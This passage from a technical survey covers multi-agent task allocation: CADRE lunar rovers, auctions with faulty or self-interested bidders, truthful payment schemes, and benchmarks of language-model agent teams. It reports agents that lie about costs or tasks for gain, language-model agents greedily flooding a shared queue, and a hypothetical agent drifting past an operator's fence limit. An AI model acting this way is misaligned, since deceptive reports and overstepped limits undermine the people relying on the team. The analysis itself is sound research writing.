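In a simulation with four agents, agent 3 had a full battery and a nearly ideal temperature, and it led with a score of 0.988. Agents 2, 4 and 1 scored 0.643, 0.554 and 0.538. When agents 4, 3 and 2 dropped out in turn, the lead stayed with agent 3, then passed to agent 2 and finally to agent 1. Agents 4 and 3 each took over when they came back. CADRE's flight software also gives the current leader a bonus, so that small changes in the scores don't keep changing the leader.

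If the network splits, each group elects its own leader. Under the majority rule described in the previous section, a team of four that split into two pairs could not reassign any tasks. With CADRE's approach, both pairs would keep working, but they might explore the same ground twice.

The leader collects data from the other agents every ten seconds and reviews the plan every second. It schedules tasks in order of priority and leaves out any that would exceed the limits on time, battery charge or processor temperature. Around lunar noon, a rover can drive for only a few minutes before its processor passes 65 °C.

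For mapping, the leader divides the unexplored area into as many parts as there are rovers. Each rover explores its own part, and if one stops, the others can continue. For driving in formation, the leader gives each rover a corridor with times attached. If one rover can't stay inside its corridor, they all have to stop while the leader works out a new route.

Each rover also checks its tasks against its own battery and temperature, so if a leader with old information assigns a task the rover can't safely do, the rover will refuse it. This check doesn't cover the formation, because a rover can't observe the state of the others. If one leaves its corridor, the others keep driving until the leader's order to stop arrives. Rabideau and colleagues suspect that no design can avoid this weakness when messages are slow. They reduced the stop order to a single task number to give it the best chance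 of getting through.

### Changing leaders without mixing plans

A change of leader could leave a rover with tasks from two plans. To prevent this, CADRE's old leader stops assigning tasks once it learns of the change. Each agent drops the tasks it hasn't started, ends or finishes the ones under way, and tells the new leader that it is ready. The new leader starts planning only after every participating agent has reported.

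The new leader doesn't need anything from the old one, which may have broken down. As a further precaution, one other agent, the "designated survivor", keeps a copy of the leader's data. Changing leaders takes time because healthy rovers must interrupt their work, and a missing reply could hold up the whole team. Rabideau and colleagues put the idle time after losing a leader at no more than ten seconds, although this doesn't seem to include the wait for running tasks to end.

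### Tests on Earth, and a launch still to come

The developers first simulated tasks that started late, ran too long, ended early or failed, and found several bugs in the task definitions. They then drove simplified versions of the rovers in JPL's outdoor Mars Yard. These rovers explored areas of up to 22 by 13 metres and drove in formation to points 6 to 20 metres away. When one rover couldn't follow its corridor, they all stopped, as intended. The team also changed leaders at different stages of the experiments.

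The rovers that will fly to the Moon were tested only in a clean room, where they remained stationary. In tests lasting more than nine hours, the software planned around real temperature and battery readings and responded correctly to sudden changes in both. All four agents took part in these tests, but only three took part in the outdoor ones, so no test combined the full team with driving over rough ground. Rabideau and colleagues describe which behaviours worked but don't say how often those behaviours failed.

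CADRE has not yet flown. JPL's *NASA’s Mini Rover Team Is Packed for Lunar Journey* (2025) reported that staff shipped the rovers in February 2025 to join their lander. The lander's launch has slipped several times since. In August 2026, the *Nova-C IM-3* page on the launch tracker Space Launch Now gave the first quarter of 2027 as the earliest date. Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reported in November that NASA's schedule still listed the mission for early 2027. The chief executive of Intuitive Machines, which builds the lander, spoke of March or April, but may have meant only a satellite the company plans to launch.

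### What the machines settle and what people fix

None of these systems holds an auction, and each lets the machines settle only part of the work:

| System | What the machines settle | What people fix beforehand | What the ground does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling, GPS signals | Which satellite uses which signals | The number of signals and how to value them | Receives the data |
| Starling, maneuvers | The burns in each plan | The formation and the speed limits | Checks each plan and permits or refuses it |
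| Starling with Starlink | The new flight path | The risk threshold and the three labels | Screens paths and relays claims |
| CADRE | The leader, the schedule and who explores where | The area, the formation, the safety limits and the working hours | Sets goals and can exclude a rover |

CADRE's operators also supply the complete list of tasks the planner can choose from, according to Rabideau, Russino and colleagues in *Multi-Robot Cooperative Autonomy on the Moon*. The leader can repeat, delay or leave out tasks, but can't add new ones. A hardware timer, which the planning software can't override, shuts down every agent at 25 and 55 minutes past each hour.

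The machines have the most freedom where mistakes do little harm. Starling's satellites could choose GPS signals without human approval, but their rate of agreement would be too low for rovers driving in formation.

A fixed limit works better without the ground when the rover or satellite can check it using information it already has. A CADRE rover can enforce its own battery limit even if it loses all contact, but it needs a message from the leader to know that the formation has broken up. Starling's software could check a plan against the 0.6 metre-per-second limit on board, but to check for collisions with other operators' satellites it needed their latest planned paths, which came through the ground.

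## Agents that misreport their costs, by fault or by interest

In an auction where the lowest bid wins, a robot that bids too low wins tasks it can't do. Suppose robot B in the running example has a broken motor, and its software reports a cost of 0 for every task. B wins the tasks at 4 and −5 and never moves. A could have done both, but it lost the auction and stays idle. An intruder who took control of B could cause the same failure on purpose.

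Some designs assume that agents never deliberately misreport their costs. *Hierarchically Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation System* (2024) describes a robot auction under the assumption that "The robot's sensors are noisy, but the robots are honest."

### Faulty bidders

In the bundle algorithm the highest score wins, so an agent does harm by bidding too high. Wang, Hudack and Mou (2021), in *Distributed Algorithm with Resilience for Multi-Agent Task Allocation*, point out that one agent can bid an enormous score on every task and then leave the network. Its bids stay on record, and the other agents can't beat them, so they bid on nothing and the tasks stay blocked. A timeout like those described earlier could free the tasks once the agent falls silent, but not while it keeps sending messages.

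Wang, Hudack and Mou propose an alternative in which every agent bids again on every task in each round, including those it already holds, and adds at most one task to its bundle. An old bid therefore disappears once its sender has left. In simulations with 20 agents and no attacker, the total score stayed within 0.2% of the bundle algorithm's. But the agents must work in synchronized rounds, and the method gives no protection while the attacker is still bidding. The researchers argue that an attacker who stays will reveal itself, but this helps only if the other agents have a rule for excluding it.

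Robots can discard plainly impossible bids, such as a score of 1,000 for a task worth 20 points, but a false bid of 19 would pass the check. Bidding again at the wrong time can also do harm. *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* (2014) found that consensus-based auctions are vulnerable to a "rebidding attack", which can keep the agents from settling on an assignment.

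### Different bids to different robots

A faulty robot may also send conflicting bids. Suppose A bids 5 for a task and B bids 9, while C tells A that its bid is 3 and tells B that it is 8. A leaves the task to C, B believes that A has won, and C does nothing. Even if A and B compare what they heard, B can't tell whether C sent two different bids or A is misquoting C.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) studied this difficulty in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which a commander sends an order to several lieutenants and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. In an auction, the bidder corresponds to the commander and its bid to the order. A solution must ensure that all the honest robots use the same value for the bid and that, if the bidder is honest, this value is the one it sent.

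If up to f robots may be faulty in any way, and messages carry no signatures, a team needs at least 3f + 1 members to agree on each robot's reported cost. Three robots can't tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose robot C tells B that its cost is 8, and A tells B that C reported 3. If A is lying, B must use 8, because C is honest. If C is lying and told A and B different costs, B receives the same messages and so uses 8 again. A uses 3 by the same reasoning, so the two honest robots hold different values for C's cost. The limit also applies to larger teams, because if a protocol let 3f robots tolerate f faults, three robots could each simulate a third of that team and tolerate one.

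Adding a fourth robot, D, solves the problem. C sends its bid to the other three, they tell one another what they received, and each takes the middle value. If C sends 3, 8 and 20, they all end up with the same three numbers and use 8. If C honestly sends 8 to everyone and D misquotes it, A and B each have two 8s, so they still use 8. This takes nine messages per bid. Tolerating two faults takes seven robots and 156 messages per bid. The method also requires that messages between honest robots always arrive and that robots can detect missing messages, conditions that a poor radio link doesn't meet.

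Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem easier. A and B can show each other the signed bids of 3 and 8 they received from C. Both then know that C is faulty and can apply the same rule, such as ignoring C. Three robots are then enough to handle one faulty robot, and Lamport and colleagues give a procedure that works for any number of faulty robots.

### Why agreement doesn't make a bid true

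All of these methods ensure that the robots use the same bid, but the bid may still be false. If C has a broken motor but still sends everyone a bid of 3, the others agree on 3 and give C the task. A signature would prove that C sent the bid, but not that C can do the work. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may likewise give computers meaningless values, and that agreement only guarantees that every processor uses the same value.

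The limitation remains when several machines share the auctioneer's job. In *A Distributed Auctioneer for Resource Allocation in Decentralized Systems* (2016), the auctioneers agree on one version of each bid and replace any invalid bid with a valid one fixed in advance, but this does not catch false bids that are valid.

Lamport and colleagues recommend using several separate devices, such as extra radars, for important inputs. Robots can similarly cross-check claims about things that other robots can observe. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) gives an example with seven robots, two of which broadcast false sightings of a target. Two honest robots travel to the false locations, while another sees the real target. The paper's protocol builds a blocklist from the robots' accusations against each other.

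*A Blockchain Framework for Equitable and Secure Task Allocation in Robot Swarms* (Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated robots that deposit digital tokens with each report of a landmark or an open area. When enough deposits back the reports about one place, a vote weighted by deposit decides which reports are right, and the robots on the losing side forfeit their deposits to the winners. A robot that keeps making false reports therefore loses influence. Systems of this kind usually assume that misbehaving robots hold no more than a third of the tokens.

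A robot's own costs are harder to check, because the others can visit a landmark but can't read B's battery. Comparing B's bid with the others' bids doesn't show whether it is correct, because robots stand in different places and honest bids can differ widely. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025) filter out suspicious messages, but those messages contain quantities that the agents are supposed to combine into a common value, and bids aren't meant to be combined that way.

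### Bargaining by concession

An agent with a separate owner may misreport its costs because the owner benefits. The computer scientists Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein studied this in what they call task-oriented domains, where each agent starts with its own tasks and could do them all itself, but the agents may save work by redistributing them. The cost of a set of tasks depends only on which tasks are in it.

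In their main example, two postmen leave the post office, deliver letters and walk back. A postman's saving from a deal is the distance he would walk alone minus the distance he walks under the deal. If the postmen can't agree, each delivers his own letters and saves nothing.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, have the agents bargain by a monotonic concession protocol:

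1. Both agents propose a deal at the same time. They may propose only deals that leave neither worse off than working alone, and that they couldn't improve for one without harming the other.
2. If an agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other asked for, they have a deal.
3. Otherwise, each agent repeats its proposal or concedes by asking for less. Neither may ask for more than before.
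4. If both repeat their proposals, the negotiation fails.

The protocol doesn't say who should concede. The Zeuthen strategy, named after the economist Frederik Zeuthen, decides this by comparing how much each agent can afford to risk a breakdown:

risk = (saving from own proposal − saving from the other's proposal) / saving from own proposal

The agent with the lower risk concedes, by just enough to make the other concede next. If the risks are equal, both concede. Suppose there are three possible deals:

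| Deal | A saves | B saves | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Y | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Z | 2 | 6 | 12 |

A proposes X and B proposes Z. A's risk is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75 and B's is (6 − 1)/6 = 0.83, so A, whose risk is lower, concedes and proposes Y. A's risk is now 0.67 and B's is 0.33, so B concedes and they agree on Y. The economist John Harsanyi proved that two agents using this strategy always reach the deal with the largest product of savings.

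An owner can exploit an agent known to use the strategy. When both agents are due to make a final concession, the owner's agent can hold firm and let the other give way. Zlotkin and Rosenschein correct this by having each agent concede at the last step with a calculated probability. Neither owner can then gain by switching strategies, but both agents may hold firm and lose a deal that would have helped both.

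### Lies about tasks

To calculate the savings, each agent must know the other's tasks. If each agent initially knows only its own tasks, the two can announce their tasks before bargaining, but either could lie.

An agent can hide a task. Suppose eight streets of length 1 form a loop with the post office at one corner. Agent A has a letter for the next corner and another for a corner three streets away in the other direction. Agent B has a letter for the corner opposite the post office. Each would walk 8 alone, and a single trip around the loop delivers everything. If both report their letters honestly, they toss a coin to decide who makes the trip, and each walks 4 on average.

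If A hides the nearer letter, its announced work requires walking only 6, so it can refuse to walk the whole loop. B has to go to the opposite corner anyway, so it takes both announced letters and walks 8. A walks 2 to deliver the hidden letter itself.

A lottery can make this lie unprofitable. In an all-or-nothing deal, one agent does all the announced work, and the agents set the odds so that their expected savings are equal. If A does the work with probability p, it appears to save 6 − 8p and B saves 8p, which gives p = 3/8. A then actually walks an average of 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25, slightly more than the 4 it would walk if honest.

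An agent can also announce a phantom task, one that doesn't exist. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) gives an example in which two agents, A and B, both have letters for a near mailbox and a far one, in different directions. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the near mailbox and save 3 each on average. If A invents a letter for a place well beyond the near mailbox, only A can reasonably go that way, so it is certain to get the near mailbox and saves 4. Under an all-or-nothing deal, in which one agent makes all the deliveries, B might have to deliver the invented letter and would ask for it, exposing the lie. A large enough penalty for discovered lies then makes honesty the better choice.

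A decoy is an invented task that the agent can produce on demand, for example by quickly writing a letter. In another example, A's letters cost 6 to deliver, B's cost 4, and a round trip with all of them costs 7. Under an all-or-nothing deal, where a weighted lottery picks one agent to deliver everything, honest agents save 1.5 each on average. A then adds a decoy that would raise the cost of the full round to 9 but wouldn't raise the cost of A's own trip. The new odds make B do the round more often, and A skips the decoy when A is picked. A's average saving rises to 1.72 and B's falls to 0.5. An agent can construct such a decoy without knowing the other's letters, as long as it knows that its own cost more to deliver, and the lie never leaves it worse off.

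Which lies benefit an agent depends on how the costs of tasks combine. Costs are subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. They are concave if adding a task to a set never raises the cost by more than adding it to a subset of that set would. They are modular if the cost of two sets together is the sum of their costs, minus the cost of any tasks they share. Modular costs are always concave, and concave costs are always subadditive.

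| Costs | Example | Lies that can pay when agents divide the tasks | Lies that can pay under all-or-nothing deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Postmen on any map | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Decoy, and phantom if the penalty is too small |
| Concave | Postmen on a map without loops | Hidden, phantom, decoy | None |
| Modular | Faxes, with one charge per destination | Hidden | None |

Agents can also use a lottery between two ways of dividing the tasks, which is more flexible than giving one agent everything. In 1989 Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjectured that no agent could gain from an undetectable lie under such lotteries. *The case of the lying postman* (1993) showed that an agent can still gain by hiding letters it has to deliver. Fully honest bargaining therefore needs the stricter all-or-nothing deal, in which one agent does all the work, so the job may take longer.

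### Payments that make honesty pay

The results in the table don't cover the two-robot example. They assume that costs are subadditive and that a set of tasks costs the same whichever agent does it. In the example, costs aren't subadditive, because the robots don't have to return to where they started, and B's costs differ from A's.

Suppose the robots have different owners, each owner pays for its own robot's travel, and a program chooses the allocation with the lowest reported total. With honest reports, A goes to −5 and B to 4, for a total of 10. If B's owner reports 10 instead of 5 for the task at 4, the reported total for this allocation is 15, so the program gives A both tasks, for a total of 13. B's distance falls from 5 to 0, A's rises from 5 to 13, and the actual total rises from 10 to 13. A can't distinguish this report from an honest bid by a robot standing at 14.

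If a customer paid each robot the amount it bid, B would still gain by exaggerating its cost. If A is honest, B keeps the task at 4 with any bid below 8, so its owner would try to bid just under 8. If the owner overestimates that limit and bids 10, the task again goes to the wrong robot.

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, named after three economists, remove this incentive by making each payment independent of the recipient's own bid, as long as the allocation stays the same. The program finds the allocation with the lowest reported total, and then pays each agent i:

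payment to i = lowest total if i were absent − what the other agents' tasks cost in the chosen allocation

| Robot | Lowest total without it | Other robot's cost | Payment | Own cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 13 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

To see why honesty is best, subtract an agent's true cost from its payment:

profit of i = lowest total without i − (true cost to i + reported cost to the others)

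Agent i can't change the first term. The part in brackets is the total cost of the allocation, calculated with i's true costs. The program minimizes that total if i reports honestly, so no other report can bring i a higher profit. This holds whatever the others report, which makes the mechanism strategy-proof.

If B reports 10 for the task at 4, it loses the task and its profit of 3. If it reports 7, it still receives 8. If it claims it can do both tasks for 9, it wins them and receives 13, but has to travel 14. With only one task, the rule reduces to a Vickrey auction, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid.

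### What the payments require

Somebody has to pay 17 for work that costs 10. A customer might accept this, but the bill can be much higher when competition is weak. If B stood at 90, A would do both tasks at a cost of 13 and receive 95, which is what B would need to do both alone. The owners can't simply return the surplus to the customer or divide it by a rule that depends on their bids, because that would change what each bid earns. Under the Clarke tax, a related voting procedure, participants instead pay money in, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein count as waste because it must leave the group.

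The program must also find the best allocation exactly, once for the whole team and once without each robot. As in a combinatorial auction, each robot may have to report a cost for every possible set of tasks. A faster, inexact method can bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose the program uses the sequential auction described earlier, which gives A both tasks. Under the payment formula, A receives 14 for work that costs 13. If A reports 6 instead of 4 for the task at 4, B wins that task. A then receives 9 for going to −5 at a cost of 5, and its profit rises from 1 to 4. This lie improves the allocation, but only because A guessed B's costs correctly.

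The payments also do not prevent collusion. B can claim that doing both tasks would cost it 20 instead of 14. The allocation and B's own payment stay the same, but A's payment rises from 9 to 15, and A's owner can share the gain with B's owner. If A in return claims a cost of 19 for both tasks, B receives 14, and the customer pays a total of 29. An owner who enters both robots under different names can do this without a partner.

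The payments correct only the incentive to misreport costs. A robot with a broken sensor will still submit a false bid, because it calculates its costs from faulty readings.

### When nobody else will pay

When A resold B the task at 4 after the earlier auction, the trade saved A 8 and cost B 5. If each agent alone knows its own figure, A has a reason to understate its saving and B to overstate its cost. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments would charge A 5 and give B 8, so a third party would have to supply the other 3.

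The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other rules can avoid this problem completely. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller who each know only their own value, when the ranges of possible values overlap, so that a trade may or may not be worthwhile. No set of rules can guarantee all of the following:

- The trade happens whenever it is worthwhile, and only then.
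- Neither side can gain by misreporting when the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the trade has to add money.

The theorem still applies if the agents haggle freely, because a program that took honest reports could reproduce any outcome they reached. Without a sponsor, some worthwhile trades between two owners will therefore fail.

The loss can be moderate. Suppose A's saving and B's cost are independent and each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. Under the best possible rules, they trade only if the saving exceeds the cost by at least 2.5, which captures about 84% of the possible gain. The trade in the example would go ahead, since the saving of 8 exceeds the cost of 5 by 3, but it would fail if B's cost were 6.

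The theorem also assumes that nobody can verify the values. If the owners can check travel logs afterwards and fine each other for false reports, they may be able to do better.

### Teams with one owner

The designer of a team with one owner can avoid these incentive problems by programming every robot to calculate its bids from its true costs, provided that nothing rewards a robot for its individual result. The team then needs no payments beyond those its auction uses for bookkeeping.

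The exemption doesn't cover faults or intruders, and common ownership alone doesn't guarantee it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that a single designer may build agents to compete because competition seems to make the whole system more efficient. Zhao and colleagues simulated a swarm in which each robot chooses its tasks to maximize its own reward. They set the rewards so that robots with accurate position estimates would locate landmarks and the others would explore open space. If the rewards were badly chosen, such robots could gain by misreporting, even with a common owner.

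The same can happen when a company judges each depot by its own robots' travel costs. If the manager of B's depot can adjust the formula that calculates B's bids, the manager has the same reason as a separate owner to report 10 instead of 5.

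## Language-model agents dividing work toward a shared goal

In the auctions described so far, bids are numbers that a program handles the same way every time. Language-model agents can instead divide work by talking in ordinary language. This lets them take on jobs that have no cost formula and tell each other when two jobs on the list are the same. But they can fail to divide the work even if they share an owner and a goal and have no reason to mislead each other.

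### What changes when agents negotiate in sentences

If robot B bids 5 for the task at 4, the auction rules define what B is offering and how its bid compares with A's. A language-model agent might instead write that it is well placed to handle the task. Its teammates then have to judge how much weight to give that claim, because there is no common scale for it and no formula connecting it to the agent's costs.

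Commitments also become ambiguous. "I can look at the site at 4" could be an offer, a promise or a statement about what the agent can do. If agent A means it as an offer but agent B reads it as a promise, B goes elsewhere and nobody does the task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that computers in conventional networks avoid this problem by following formally specified protocols.

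A language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so an agent may send different messages in identical situations. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, list this as one way language-model agents break the assumptions of older coordination methods. Another is semantic drift, in which the meaning of a request changes over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step.

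Suppose an operator wants the site at −5 photographed before noon, from outside the fence. Agent A asks B to photograph −5 this morning and to watch out for the fence. B asks C for pictures of −5 today. Each message is a fair summary of the one before, but C climbs the fence and takes the pictures at three in the afternoon. A checksum can't catch this, because every message arrives exactly as its sender wrote it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that drift is a basic problem for these teams, but they don't measure how often it happens.

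*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared conversation with a compact code in the game Minecraft. In one task, two agents had to deliver a crafting table. Agent A knew about the order, but only agent B knew which of them had to build the table. A had to hand over a finished table if the job was A's, or planks if it was B's. With the code, an agent's proposal listed its own steps and the steps it wanted from its partner, and fixed software checked that the two sets of steps were compatible.

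With the same DeepSeek model, the agents completed nearly all tasks by either method, but conversation took 2.8 times as many output tokens, the small pieces of text a language model generates. In this two-agent setting, talking therefore took more time and computation but caused few tasks to fail. Zhu and colleagues also checked separately whether the agents had kept their agreement and whether they had completed the original task. A team can keep its agreement in full and still fail if the agreement gave the job to the wrong agent.

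### How current teams divide work

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes several arrangements that developers use, including these:

- A lead agent splits up the job, gives the parts to helpers and combines their results. Anything that one helper learns and another needs must pass through the lead, and details often get lost on the way.
- Agents claim tasks from a shared list and keep working from one task to the next. Two of them may edit the same file or make incompatible changes.
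- Agents read and write to a shared store, with no coordinator, and each decides what to do next. They may follow the same lead twice, or keep answering each other's findings without getting anywhere.

The endless replies resemble the bids that never settle in the bundle algorithm. Developers can end the replies with a time limit or a rule that stops work after several rounds without a new finding. Anthropic recommends starting with a lead agent in most cases.

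*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that combined a lead with a shared database. The agents had to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that software can verify. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. The lead had instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the other 999 agents had instructions to expect work from it. No researcher steered them, although the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining. They finished in 28.7 hours.

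The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. A database can process claims as transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. If two agents try to claim the same task at once, the database can accept one claim and refuse the other, regardless of how the agents worded their messages.

An earlier team of dozens of agents had needed 11 days and a researcher's direction to prove the same theorem. According to Zhang and colleagues, its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which pieces were ready to work on. The later team managed without this platform, but it had a newer model and results from the first proof, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better coordination. Lean's checker also protected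 both teams from a common failure by rejecting faulty proofs that agents believed were correct.

Agents can also divide work by open discussion. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents received the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 software projects and shared a forum where they could coordinate. They built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw. With the Mythos Preview model, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's finds were outside the core code that the independent agents searched, and within that code the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Much of the team's advantage therefore came from being free to search outside the core code.

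Teams are expensive to run. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* estimates that they typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent doing equivalent work. How much time they save depends on the job. If a fraction p of the work can proceed in parallel, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from s agents to:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law limits the speedup from five agents to about 3.6 times when 90% of the work is parallel, and about 1.2 times when 20% is. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five agents sets of twenty programming tasks, already divided among them. As the law predicts, the teams gained the most speed on mostly parallel jobs and almost none on jobs in which each step depended on the last. Even on the parallel jobs, teams using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the limit. When the agents had to choose their own tasks, they also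 had to deal with conflicting changes and the overhead of extra messages.

### Five philosophers and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests coordination with the dining philosophers puzzle, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, no forks remain and nobody can eat, a situation called deadlock. The forks can stand for anything that agents must share, such as files or charging points.

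In each turn, an agent could take its left fork, take its right fork, release what it held, or wait. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted an episode as deadlocked if the agents ever held all the forks without anyone holding two, or if they missed their target for meals within 30 turns. An agent could still put its fork down after a deadlock, so the rates show how often groups got into trouble, and not how often they were stuck for good. These are the rates for five agents that couldn't exchange messages:

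| Agents | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, random moves did better than every model, although with 20 or 30 episodes per result, the gap between random moves and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Agents that run the same model, with the same instructions and equivalent positions, tend to make the same move at the same time. Taking turns helps because each agent can see what the last one did. Even with turns, Claude Opus 4.5 often failed because its agents waited too much and ran out of turns.

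Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, with all agents still acting at once:

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last three turns | 85% | 0.15 |
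| Instruction to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Fixed rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

In a single round, all the agents write at once, so none can respond to the others before acting. Further rounds give them time to settle on different moves. Even with three rounds, the agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time, so an announcement was much less reliable than a binding bid. The 0% result comes from only 20 episodes, so the true rate could be as high as about 16%.

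The improvement with ten agents isn't good evidence that larger teams coordinate better. Deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely with more agents. The deadlock rate also fell for agents that acted at random, from 13% to 0%.

Under the fixed rule, even-numbered agents take their right fork first and odd-numbered agents take their left. The five agents deadlock only if each holds one fork and all hold the fork on the same side, which can't happen as long as everyone follows the rule. The rule needed no messages and produced more meals than discussion did, although the agents shared them less evenly.

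Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that whether a team deadlocks depends on the protocol, not the model's capability. Their results support the claim about the protocol better than the claim about capability. They tested most of the remedies on one model, and deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% across models using the same protocol.

### Agreeing without talking

Robots with poor radio links can't hold three rounds of discussion before every move. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) tested whether agents can settle conflicts without discussion. Two to six simulated robots had to reach different goals on a grid, and the aim was for the last robot to arrive as early as possible. Each robot knew the whole map and ranked the goals, and the robots exchanged their rankings once.

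When several robots chose the same goal, each queried its own copy of a language model about which robot should get it. If all the copies named the same robot, that robot took the goal and the others went to their next choices. If not, the robots waited one step and tried again. After a second disagreement, a random draw decided which robot got the goal.

In one case, robot 1 was 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 was 4 steps from G and 8 from H. A rule that always favours the lower-numbered robot would send robot 1 to G, and robot 2 would reach H after 8 steps. Both copies of the model chose robot 2 for G instead, so the team finished in 5 steps.

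Sinishaw and colleagues ran seven small models on 100 maps, five times each, which produced 8,511 conflicts. The last two columns give the average number of steps until the last robot arrived, first when the models settled conflicts and then when the lower-numbered robot always won:

| Model | Agreed at first attempt | Models decide | Lower number wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 13.78 | 14.06 |
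| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 13.74 | 14.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 15.37 | 18.13 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 14.77 | 16.21 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 14.26 | 15.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 17.07 | 18.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 17.36 | 18.26 |

Two robots naming a winner at random would agree half the time, so 60.6% agreement is a poor result. A greedy rule that sent robots to the nearest goals without using a language model averaged 16.11 steps, fewer than either Llama model. The averages leave out failed runs, which slightly favours the greedy rule because it failed in 10 of 500 runs, compared with 4 and 0 for the Llama models.

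Agreement also didn't guarantee a good allocation. The copies of Qwen2.5-VL nearly always reached agreement, but their initial rankings clashed more than twice as often as those of the Gemma models, and the robots took longer to finish.

The best possible assignment averaged 13.17 steps. With at most six robots and six goals, there were no more than 720 possible assignments, and every robot had the information to compare them. Robots running the same short program would all have found the best one without conflict, as in Starling's planning from shared data. The experiment shows that language models can agree without communicating, but on a problem that ordinary software solves better. Their judgement would be more useful for choices that can't be made by comparing distances.

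Similarity between agents caused deadlocks among the dining philosophers, but it helped the robots because they had to give the same answer to a shared question instead of making different moves. A designer may be able to turn a problem like the philosophers' into one like the robots' by asking each agent to name the whole allocation instead of its own next move. Sinishaw and colleagues used identical copies with random variation turned off, so agents built on different models might agree less often.

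Similar agents also get in each other's way in ordinary work. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their separate copies of a project the same name. In another, agents that could coordinate only through a shared job queue all tried to get ahead by checking it up to 30 times a second. During one run, they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

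### What goes wrong in longer projects

Cemri and colleagues published the best-known list of failures in 2025. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, the list is based on more than 1,600 records of agent teams working on coding, mathematics and general tasks, and it sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups. Failures in the first group came from poor team design, such as unclear roles. In the second, agents misunderstood each other, or withheld or ignored information. In the third, the team didn't check the result properly. The first two groups made up 79% of failures.

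*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) notes that researchers had identified such coordination problems decades before language models. What's new is that roles and protocols now often exist only as natural-language text. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) considers misunderstandings between agents the hardest group of problems to fix. A developer can rewrite an unclear role, but better instructions don't help much when agents misjudge what their teammates need to know.

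Newer work mostly reuses the same records. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, analysed 851 of them to test whether a team's communication structure affects how it fails. Teams that passed work down a line tended to lose information on the way. In teams with a central agent, checks on the results tended to go wrong. Teams that shared a pool of messages more often departed from the task or contradicted themselves. These teams ran on different software, which could have caused the pattern, but Liu and colleagues found similar associations in 408 further runs that used the same program for every structure.

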